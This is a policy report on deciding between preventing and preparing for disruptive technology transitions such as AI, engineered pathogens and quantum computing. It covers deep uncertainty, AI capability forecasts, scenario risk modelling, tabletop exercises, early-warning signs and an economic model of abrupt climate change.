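# Governing advanced technology transitions under deep uncertainty: when to prevent and when to prepare

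## What has to be decided: uncertain transitions and two ways to meet them

When a new technology may change society abruptly and permanently, governments, companies and scientific bodies have to decide how much effort to put into preventing or delaying the change and how much into preparing for it. The choice is hard because nobody can say with confidence whether the change will come, when, or how much harm it will do.

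The right answer can differ from one technology to another. Suppose that biologists learn to build a microbe that spreads from person to person and kills most of the people it infects. Once it was released, nobody could recall it, and people would die in large numbers while laboratories were still working on a vaccine. Nearly all the useful work is therefore in preventing its release. Preparation can do much more against a quantum computer (a machine that uses quantum states of matter to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can). A large enough one would break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. Nobody knows when that will happen, but cryptographers already have replacements that they expect to withstand such a machine, and banks and governments can install them in advance. They do not need to stop anyone from building the computer,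 which would also have good uses.

### What counts as a transition

The phrase "advanced technology transition" comes from Andrew Maynard, a former physicist who is professor of the subject at Arizona State University. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) describes it as both a field and a broad framework for handling potentially disruptive technologies. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week, Andrew Maynard, Tech Transitions Expert*, he counts artificial intelligence (AI), gene editing, quantum technologies, neuroscience and robotics among the sources of such transitions, and argues that these technologies speed one another up.

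In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Maynard (2023) compares the time a technology's consequences take to appear with the time society needs to address them through innovation. Trial and error works as long as the consequences appear much more slowly than society can respond, because people can fix a fault before it does much damage. It stops working when the consequences come faster than the fixes, and changes then tend to reinforce themselves instead of dying down.

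A technology transition is a shift, driven by a new technology, after which important parts of society work differently and cannot easily return to the old way. This working definition includes the difficulty of going back because speed alone is a poor test. Some consequences of past innovation came slowly and still proved very hard to undo. According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement*, earlier innovations always outpaced their consequences, and AI may not. This oversimplifies the history. Maynard also attributes the vast majority of today's social, environmental and economic problems to past innovation, which would be odd if society had always fixed things in time.

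### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

An insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses knows roughly how many will burn next year, though not which ones. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called such calculable cases "risk" and the rest "uncertainty". The year in which a quantum computer will break encryption is uncertain in Knight's sense, because everybody can name the outcome but experts have no agreed odds for it. Ignorance is worse, because nobody has foreseen the outcome that matters.

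*Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, describes five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, analysts admit some doubt but only vary their model's inputs slightly. At level 2, they can assign probabilities to the possible futures. At level 3, they can rank the futures by likelihood but cannot assign probabilities. At level 4, they can list plausible futures but cannot rank them or cannot agree on a ranking. At level 5, recognised ignorance, they know only that they do not know. One of the entry's examples is the 2011 Japanese earthquake, which led to a tsunami, then a nuclear disaster, then worldwide shortages of car parts.

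By the standard definition, which goes back to Robert Lempert and colleagues in 2003, a situation is deeply uncertain when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. A situation can therefore be deeply uncertain even when every expert has a firm estimate, if those estimates conflict. Two governments may even accept the same odds for the outcomes of releasing an engineered mosquito and still disagree about what to do, because only one of them minds the loss of a species. Research can also increase uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues point out, by revealing that a process is more complicated than anyone had supposed.

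A parliament that relies on probabilities has to decide whose to use. A strict Bayesian, who treats every degree of belief as a probability, will object that anyone can put a number on anything, and that people who refuse to do so still act as if they had one. That may well be right for a single person, but it doesn't settle the parliament's choice.

### Thresholds and hazard rates

Uncertainty matters more because small steps can have large effects in many systems, so a government cannot always take a step, look at the result, and step back. Suppose 100 people carry an infection and each case causes 0.8 further cases on average. The outbreak dies out after about 500 cases in all. At 0.9 further cases, the total is about 1,000. At 1.1, the thirtieth round of infection produces more than 1,700 new cases, and the outbreak keeps growing until there are too few people left to infect. Both increases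 look small, but the second crosses a threshold, a level of some quantity beyond which a system changes abruptly.

In this case simple arithmetic puts the threshold at 1, but for a new technology its location is usually unknown. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger AI models to water freezing at a certain temperature. Their early example is the language model GPT-3, which in 2020 could pick up a new task from a few demonstrations. It had much the same structure as its predecessors but was larger. Developers could not have predicted which ability would appear at which size.

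What a society can learn from having come this far unharmed depends on the kind of danger. Suppose that a fixed threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100 on a scale of exposure, that every location is equally likely, and that any damage shows at once. A society that has reached 40 without harm knows that the threshold is higher, so it can safely stay at 40 forever. If it moves to 50, the risk of harm is one in six, because the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining 60 units, and ten of those units lie between 40 and 50.

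Other dangers strike at random rather than at a threshold that could be located. They have a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the laboratories holding a dangerous microbe have a hazard rate of 2% a year for an escape. After twenty years without an escape, the rate for the next year is still 2%. If the rate itself is uncertain, quiet years are evidence that it is low. Suppose it is equally likely at the start to be 1% or 10%, for an average of 5.5%. Twenty quiet years are far more probable under the lower rate, and Bayes' rule (the formula for updating odds on evidence) brings the average down to about 2.2%. But no run of quiet years can bring it below 1%. Keeping the work at its current level therefore does not make it safe, as it would if the danger began only at a fixed threshold that had not been reached. To lower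 the danger, the laboratories have to do less of the work or do it differently.

The choice between these two pictures affects policy. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) modeled the climate and the economy with a simulated policymaker who revises an estimate of where the threshold lies after seeing how the system responds in each period. The possibility of tipping raised the best carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered peak warming under the best policy by up to 0.5°C.

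In both cases, when damage is delayed, reaching a level without visible harm does not show that the level is safe. If damage takes thirty years to appear, a society that reached 40 last year has so far learned only whether the level it had reached thirty years ago was safe. It may already have crossed the threshold, in which case it is too late to prevent the damage by stopping, and the society can only limit it.

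### Lowering the chance or lowering the harm

Prevention is action that makes a harmful transition less likely or delays it. Adaptation is action that reduces the harm done by a transition that does happen. Preparation is the part of adaptation that somebody must pay for in advance, even if the transition never comes. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand a shock, recover from it and adjust. Preparation builds resilience, but a country also gets some from things that were not meant as preparation, such as household savings.

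This vocabulary is rooted in two terms from the economics of insurance, self-protection and self-insurance. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, credits them to a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller if it occurs. Against hackers, firewalls and training in spotting fraudulent emails are self-protection, while backups and recovery plans are self-insurance. Against floods, barriers and sealed doors are self-protection, while moving the electrical equipment upstairs is self-insurance.

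A 10% chance of losing 100 has an expected loss (probability times size) of 10. Halving either the probability or the size reduces the expected loss to 5, but the two are not equivalent for a society that could survive a loss of 50 but not a loss of 100. No known preparation would reduce the loss from the lethal microbe to something bearable, which is a reason to put more effort into prevention. Splitting a budget between prevention and preparation calls for a formal model, at least where the probability estimates are good enough to use in one.

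The older pair of terms does not match the newer ones exactly. Chong treats self-insurance as something done before the loss, so it corresponds to preparation and excludes anything done afterwards. A single-period model cannot represent delay. Five measures show where the classification is easy and where it is difficult.

| Measure | What it changes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on building the lethal microbe | The chance of a release | Prevention |
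| A stockpile of protective equipment | The number of deaths after a release | Preparation |
| Quarantine once people are falling ill | The number of deaths, at a cost that arises only if the release happens | Adaptation, but not preparation |
| New encryption, installed early | The harm that a quantum computer can do, but not its date of arrival | Preparation |
| A year's hold on a powerful AI model while engineers repair the software it could attack | The date at which attackers get the model, and the state of the defences on that date | Prevention in form, preparation in purpose |

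Whether the encryption row counts as prevention or preparation depends on the event in question. New encryption lowers the probability that a thief reads a bank's messages, so it helps prevent theft and is a form of self-protection, like a firewall. But this report treats the transition as the event, in this case the arrival of the quantum computer, so it classifies new encryption as preparation.

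The value of the hold in the last row depends on how many flaws the engineers repair during the year. If they repair most of them, the model may do little damage when it comes out, but if they repair none, the hold only delays the same harm. People may be able to slow a technology that they cannot stop, and a modest delay can be worth having. This weakens a common argument against prevention. Maynard told the seminar that ASU News covered, "We cannot stop the emergence of transformative AI", and concluded that society can only steer it.

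Some measures both prevent and prepare. Vaccination before an outbreak protects vaccinated people from severe illness, and if enough people take part, each case leads on average to fewer than one more, so no epidemic starts. Chong adds that prevention and preparation affect each other's cost. They compete when they draw on the same staff and budget, and help each other when a single upgrade covers the set-up costs of both.

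### Acting before the effects are visible

Prevention has to come early, when people know least about a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While authorities can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have invested in the technology and users have come to depend on it.

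Fast growth makes the dilemma worse. In The Innovator, Maynard borrows a thought experiment from Al Bartlett. A beaker holds one bacterium at 11 p.m., and the population doubles every minute until it fills the beaker at midnight. The beaker is half full at 11:59 but only about 3% full at 11:55, when an observer waiting for a visible problem would see no reason to act.

Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time even as information improves. They compare this to a pandemic, where closing borders helps most before anyone knows much about the disease and does little once it has spread. But closing borders is just as disruptive if the disease turns out to be mild, so acting early on thin evidence will sometimes do serious harm for no benefit.

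Early action need not mean a ban, however. In the early 2000s, some people feared that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms, would produce self-copying machines that turned the planet into "gray goo". In The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, Maynard and a colleague recall that the field responded with consensus standards and with partnerships that brought in outside critics. These measures left the technology free to develop, and the two writers credit them with laying the foundation for its success. That claim is hard to check, because Maynard helped lead the work and nobody can observe how the technology would have fared without it.

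Collingridge proposed similar remedies, which Genus and Stirling complain are often neglected by people who cite the dilemma. He advised keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when someone makes a mistake. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. These measures limit the harm from wrong predictions, though they don't make the future easier to predict.

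Those who govern a transition therefore face several decisions, in roughly this order. They first identify which transitions are plausible and what early signs each would give. Then they judge whether the odds are reliable enough to calculate with. If so, they can use costs and probabilities to decide how to divide their effort between prevention and preparation. If not, they look for a strategy that does acceptably well across many futures. It makes sense to choose particular tools, such as bans, licences or stockpiles, only after this step, because a tool that suits a rare microbe may be useless against software that anyone can copy. Finally, they agree in advance on what evidence would change the plan. A government faces the same decisions for AI, gene editing and quantum technology, but it should not expect to arrive at the same mix of prevention and preparation for each.

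## Looking ahead: forecasts, scenarios, exercises and warning signs

A government can look ahead to a technology transition in four main ways. It can forecast dates and probabilities by extending trends and asking experts. It can write scenarios that describe how harm could come about, and attach numbers to them. It can put its officials through a simulated crisis and list what they found they lacked. It can also watch for statistical signs that a system is losing stability. Where such signs exist at all, they can give warning before the system crosses a threshold.

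### Trends and expert forecasts

The simplest forecast extends a trend in past data. For AI, the best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It gives the models tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

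Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. If that continues, 27 hours will become about 270 by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. But METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 27 hours would become about 89, or a little over two working weeks. Forecasters have to choose which period to extrapolate from, and the data alone don't determine that choice.

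The measurements are also getting harder to make. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the guess much too conservative. Yet the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Long tasks are expensive, since somebody has to pay skilled people to do them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR lacks the capacity to test every new model.

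Experts can consider factors that a trend line leaves out, but their recent record on AI is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

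| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
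| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| First AI solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters | None by now | None |

People who have not revised their forecasts since early 2025 should probably move them earlier. But Todd had corrected the main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. Anyone who has already made a similar correction would count the same evidence twice by shifting again. The misses are also not independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others reasoned the same way, the misses in the first four rows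 of the table are closer to a single mistake than to four separate ones.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, depicted very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. But the scenario was too low on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The last row of the table matters most for transitions, because a transition is a change in how society works. Forecasters were right that the economy would carry on much as before. Their errors about test scores are therefore a good reason to have plans ready for an early arrival of powerful AI, but a weak reason to expect its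 social effects early. These errors are not evidence about quantum computers or gene editing.

The trend may also measure the wrong thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google released on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may have little to do with the models, because a real task can fail when the instructions are vague or when nobody could have done it. But METR's own update also suggests that models do worse on real work than benchmark scores imply. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged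 none of the designs useful.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are also complicated by people meaning different things by the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

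Sarma and colleagues found that estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They take this shift as a real signal, but note that no AGI forecasts have yet been resolved, so nobody's accuracy on the question can be checked. Forecasters who share a definition, an employer and the same data still often disagree. They therefore advise governments to use AGI forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability.

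### Scenarios with numbers attached

Even a correct forecast of when a new capability will arrive doesn't show how it could harm anyone. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that analysts first write down a causal chain from a hazard (the source of danger) to a harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how bad the result would be.

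In an invented example, ten criminal groups a year try to attack a city's water supply. Each group has to write malicious software with the help of an AI model, get it into the water company's network, and reach the pump controls before staff notice. Five of the groups are skilled and have a 50% chance of success at each step. The other five are unskilled and have a 10% chance. A skilled group therefore has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of completing all three steps, and an unskilled group has a 0.1% chance. On average, the ten groups carry out about 0.63 successful attacks a year. If each successful attack does $100 million of damage, the expected loss is about $63 million a year.

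An analyst who ignored the difference in skill would use the average chance, 30%, at every step. That gives 2.7% per group and an expected loss of only $27 million. These figures are too low because the steps are not independent. A group that has managed the first step is probably skilled, so it is more likely than average to manage the second. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI tends to overlook such dependencies. The remedies they discuss include Bayesian networks, which specify how each probability depends on the others, and Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the chain thousands of times with inputs drawn from a plausible range.

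An AI model's high score on hacking tasks is evidence about the first step in the chain, and perhaps the second, but not about how many groups will try or how quickly the staff will notice. Touzet and colleagues note more generally that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, while most published estimates of AI risk go little further than the scores. Writing down the whole chain also lets a government see which part each policy would change. Restricting the AI model would lower the first probability, and a reserve water supply would lower the damage.

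Building such a chain takes only a few weeks of expert time, but it is hard to know which chains to build. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out that *scenario analysis*, the general technique of working out several plausible futures, offers no guidance on which driving forces to combine. The outcome therefore depends largely on who takes part. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published ten scenarios for AI. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* reports that rapid transformation appears across them, whatever abilities the writers assumed AI would have. But one organisation produced all ten, so their agreement may only reflect what its staff already believed.

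CFG itself wants governments to pair scenarios with quantified projections, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do it. Analysts cannot assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of, and people tend to imagine only disasters like those of the past. The paper therefore proposes that one team write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat the process to cover more and more events that nobody had previously imagined.

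The mathematics comes from insurance. In the simplest version, the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average loss per year is the number of events expected in a year times the average loss per event. Suppose the historical record implies $10 million a year. The writers then add three new scenarios, to which the underwriters give annual probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% and losses of $500 million, $2 billion and $10 billion. These add $5 million, $10 million and $10 million, which raises the total to $35 million. An analyst who relied on history alone would have missed more than two thirds of it.

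However, if the true probability of the third scenario is 1% instead of 0.1%, that scenario alone accounts for $100 million of a $125 million total. The total therefore depends heavily on the probability that the underwriters have the least basis for estimating. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the two teams independent, and expect the process to temper exaggerated fears as well as complacency. Independence should help somewhat, because someone who has spent weeks making a story vivid may come to find it likely, although every added detail makes it less so.

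Their precedent is a US programme for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. This shows that companies can estimate the losses from an event that has never happened. But they did not have to estimate how likely the attack was. For AI catastrophes, estimating the probability is likely to be harder than estimating the losses.

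### Rehearsing the crisis

RAND also runs "Day After" exercises, in which officials act out the response to an AI emergency. Each exercise simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and the participants play the committee's members. They face an event that is both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. They work out what it means, discuss options that their staffs present, and agree on a recommendation to the president.

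Girven of RAND describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for immediate support. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials at each session (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

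In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. The participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning first among the capabilities the United States needs. Other proposals included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. The report also suggests playbooks for using the recommended capabilities.

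The priorities that participants list after an exercise depend on its scenario. People who have just spent hours fighting an imaginary pandemic will naturally want better disease surveillance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Each list is useful for planning against its own scenario, but neither helps a finance minister decide whether to spend the next billion on pandemic preparedness or on protecting power stations. The organisers make the crisis happen, so the exercise cannot show how likely it is.

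The disagreements among participants may be more informative. In Viral Uplift, their advice consistently depended on a few judgments, such as whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether it is better to restrict AI models or to pursue particular groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that advice in Two Moonshots depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended in turn on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Researchers can work on some of these questions before any crisis, when answers are most useful.

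Exercises mainly require the time of senior people, about a dozen for each run of Viral Uplift, who get practice in return. But role-players lose nothing if they choose badly, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how groups respond to a warning than behaviour in experiments with real money at stake.

### Signs that a threshold is near

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a threshold for abrupt change. This is called critical slowing down, and it can serve as a warning sign. The outbreak in the earlier example, which starts with 100 infected people, always dies out if each case causes fewer than one further case on average, but it takes longer the closer that average is to one. With an average of 0.5, fewer than one new case is expected by the seventh round of infection. With 0.8 this takes 21 rounds, with 0.9 it takes 44, and with 0.95 it takes 90. Health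 officials who notice that small outbreaks are lasting longer can therefore act before one starts to grow.

Real data seldom contain one clean shock followed by a quiet recovery. Shocks arrive all the time, and in a slow system the effects of one are still there when the next arrives. A simple model captures this:

next deviation = a × current deviation + new shock,

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. As a approaches 1, consecutive measurements become more alike, because the correlation between neighbouring values equals a. The swings also become wider, because their variance equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a². A rise in a from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples the variance. An analyst can calculate both quantities from a long record without knowing where the threshold is. Ecologists have seen such signs in a lake that they deliberately pushed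 towards a new state by adding predatory fish.

The method needs long, frequent and consistent records, which hardly exist for a new technology. It can also raise false alarms, since the swings also widen if the shocks get bigger. More fundamentally, it works only when a system loses its stability gradually. A large outside shock can overwhelm a system that was recovering well from small ones. Engineers could not have learned that the 2011 tsunami was coming by watching how a Japanese nuclear plant recovered from minor faults, however closely they watched.

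Sudden inventions also come without such warning. Nothing has to slow down before a chemist finds the missing step in making a toxin. The same is true of a quantum computer breaking encryption, and experts estimate when that will happen from engineering progress.

Critical slowing down may still be useful for monitoring the people who have to cope with an invention. Suppose a team can repair 100 software flaws a week and 80 new ones arrive. If an AI model suddenly finds 200 more, the team clears the extra work in ten weeks. If 95 new flaws arrive each week, it needs forty weeks, and at 100 it never catches up. A government that tracked these recovery times would learn when its defenders were close to being overwhelmed, but not when the next model was coming.

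The most informative warning signs about the technology itself may not be public. Sarma and colleagues consider the degree to which AI speeds up AI research to be the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and AI companies are best placed to measure it. METR obtained unusual access to one such company, Anthropic, where AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress, according to Newsroom America's summary. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is real, since publishing a warning could bring the danger closer. But the redactions also leave governments relying on conclusions they cannot check, unless they obtain the evidence privately.

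### Which findings would change a decision

Before paying for more research, a government can ask what it would do differently under each possible result. Suppose a national early-warning system for new diseases takes four years to build, and experts disagree about whether AI will be able to design dangerous viruses in two years or in four. If the government intends to build the system, it should start today in either case, so settling the disagreement would not change the decision. A finding that the danger was fifteen years away could change it, because the government might then wait for cheaper sensors. More precise forecasts are worth paying for when some plausible dates require starting now and others allow a delay.

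Many arguments about AI trends fail this test. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions once AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help. From a horizon of 27 hours, AI would reach three working weeks in about eight months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in about fifteen months if it doubles every seven. An agency that needs two years to recruit and train specialists would be late either way. Naam's objection matters more to the agency, because if success at tidy, checkable tasks does not carry over to ordinary work, it may need different specialists, or fewer of them.

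Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would lower that to 10% or leave it unchanged. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. The answers will be less certain than an extrapolated trend, because nobody can observe both policies at once, but they bear directly on whether prevention would work.

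The dispute in the Viral Uplift exercises passes the test easily. If would-be attackers can get nearly the same help from textbooks and ordinary software, restricting AI models will prevent few attacks, and the money would do more good in disease surveillance. If AI supplies a step they can't get anywhere else, restricting the models could matter more than anything done after an outbreak. Laboratory studies of how much AI helps people with such work could shift a budget between model restrictions and disease surveillance, even if nobody learned anything new about when an attack might come.

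## Dividing effort when the odds can be estimated

A government that trusts its estimates can calculate how much effort should go into prevention and how much into preparation. Economists have studied this most closely for climate change, because greenhouse gases may set off abrupt and very damaging changes. Using their models requires knowing how fast the hazard rate rises with the risky activity and how much damage each further unit of preparation avoids, both of which are hard to estimate for a new technology. The models are still useful for seeing how prevention and preparation affect each other and which quantities the best division of effort depends on.

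### A model with both kinds of effort

*Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change* (Tsur and Zemel, 2015) models a planner who controls two stocks. One is the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, Q. Production adds to it at a rate m, and natural processes remove 1% of it a year. The other is preparation capital, k, such as sea walls. The planner adds to it by investing at a rate a, and 3% of it wears out each year.

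Harmful events strike at random, with a hazard rate h(Q) that rises with the stock of gas. Each event does damage ψ(k), which falls as preparation grows, but by less with each added unit. After an event the economy continues as before, and another event may follow. The planner maximizes total benefits minus costs and expected damage, discounting the future at 3% a year.

In the long run both stocks settle down. Unless one of them ends up at its lowest or highest possible level, they must satisfy two conditions:

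u_m = h′(Q) × ψ(k) / (ρ + γ)

u_a = h(Q) × ψ′(k) / (ρ + δ)

Here u_m is the benefit of one more unit of emissions, and u_a is the welfare effect of one more unit of investment, which is negative because the money could have gone to consumption. A prime (′) denotes a rate of change. The discount rate is ρ, γ is the rate at which nature removes the gas, and δ is the rate at which preparation wears out.

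Under the condition for emissions, the planner should keep emitting until the benefit of the last unit equals all the damage it can be expected to cause. Dividing by ρ + γ adds up that damage over the years, with later years counting for less because of discounting and because some of the gas has gone by then. Under the condition for preparation, the planner should keep building until the last unit costs as much as the damage it can be expected to avoid before it wears out.

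In the paper's numerical example, the benefit of one more unit of emissions is 2 − m, where m is the current level of emissions, and an event does damage of 10 if nobody has prepared. Each unit of gas adds 0.005 to the yearly hazard rate, which Tsur and Zemel call the hazard sensitivity. If the planner cannot prepare, one more unit of gas causes expected damage of 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 a year, which adds up to 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25 over time. The planner emits until 2 − m = 1.25, so m is 0.75, and the stock settles at Q = 75, where nature removes as much gas as production adds. The paper does not publish this result, which was calculated from its formula with k held at 0.

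When the planner can also prepare, the published optimum is Q = 106.2 and k = 16.6. Preparation reduces the damage from each event to about 7.5, so an extra unit of gas does less harm (0.94 instead of 1.25). The planner therefore emits more and accepts more frequent events, about one every 1.9 years instead of every 2.7. Expected damage per year is slightly higher than without preparation, 3.98 against 3.75. The planner is still better off overall because the gains from production arrive sooner than the damage, and later damage is discounted.

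Doubling the hazard sensitivity to 0.01 moves the optimum to Q = 0 and k = 0, which means full prevention and no preparation. Without preparation, the first unit of emissions now costs 2.5 and is worth only 2. Preparation could bring the cost below 2, but Tsur and Zemel show that no level of it satisfies both conditions. Once the planner stops emitting, the hazard is zero, so sea walls would provide no benefit. But full prevention is expensive because the planner gives up all the production that causes emissions.

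The table adds two lower sensitivities. Their figures, and the whole column without preparation, are again calculated from the paper's formulas. With no restraint, the stock would reach 200.

| Hazard sensitivity | Best Q if preparation is impossible | Best Q with preparation | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 197.5 | 197.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 175 | 178.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.005 | 75 | 106.2 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

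As the danger grows, the planner prepares more, until it is better to give up the activity and stop preparing. So a government that learns a technology is more dangerous than it thought should not automatically increase both prevention and preparation.

The discount rate matters just as much. If the planner discounts the future at 1% a year instead of 3%, the same formulas give Q = 0 and k = 0 even at the original sensitivity of 0.005. Two governments with the same scientific advice could therefore choose opposite policies because one cares more about people who will live in fifty years.

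Tsur and Zemel do not offer these numbers as advice on the climate. They point out that climate catastrophes are too diverse for a model with two stocks to describe them all. In their stylised model, catastrophes recur and society survives each one. The model also describes only where policy should end up. Zemel (2015), in *Adaptation, mitigation and risk*, studied the path to that point in a simpler version and derived conditions under which preparation should start at once, start later or never start.

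### Does preparation weaken prevention?

Tsur and Zemel compare preparation to insurance, which reduces the incentive to avoid the loss. Using a related model in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, de Zeeuw and Zemel found that merely having the option to prepare later raises the optimal level of emissions now, before any preparation has begun.

Preparation can lead people to take more risk. This is no objection to preparing when the planner receives all the benefits and suffers all the damage. People with good brakes drive faster, and may well be right to. It becomes a problem when one party takes the extra risk and another bears it. If a government stockpiles vaccines and a laboratory then relaxes its safety rules, the laboratory saves money while the public loses some of the protection it paid for. The government then has to hold the laboratory to its old standard or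 expect less protection from the stockpile than its designers promised.

At a sensitivity of 0.0001, however, preparation raises the best Q by only a tenth of a unit, because there was little restraint to weaken. De Zeeuw and Zemel also found a strong opposing effect. When the hazard rises steeply with pollution, the best emissions before a shift can be even lower than those after it, because the planner is still trying to prevent the shift.

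### Saving as a form of preparation

Sea walls help only against floods, but a society can also prepare by having more productive capital of every kind when a shock arrives. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2018) concludes that when warming makes a climate tipping point more imminent, governments should price carbon to make the tipping less imminent and also adjust capital beforehand. In Tsur and Zemel's example, the right price would be 0.94 per unit of emissions, which is the expected damage from the last unit.

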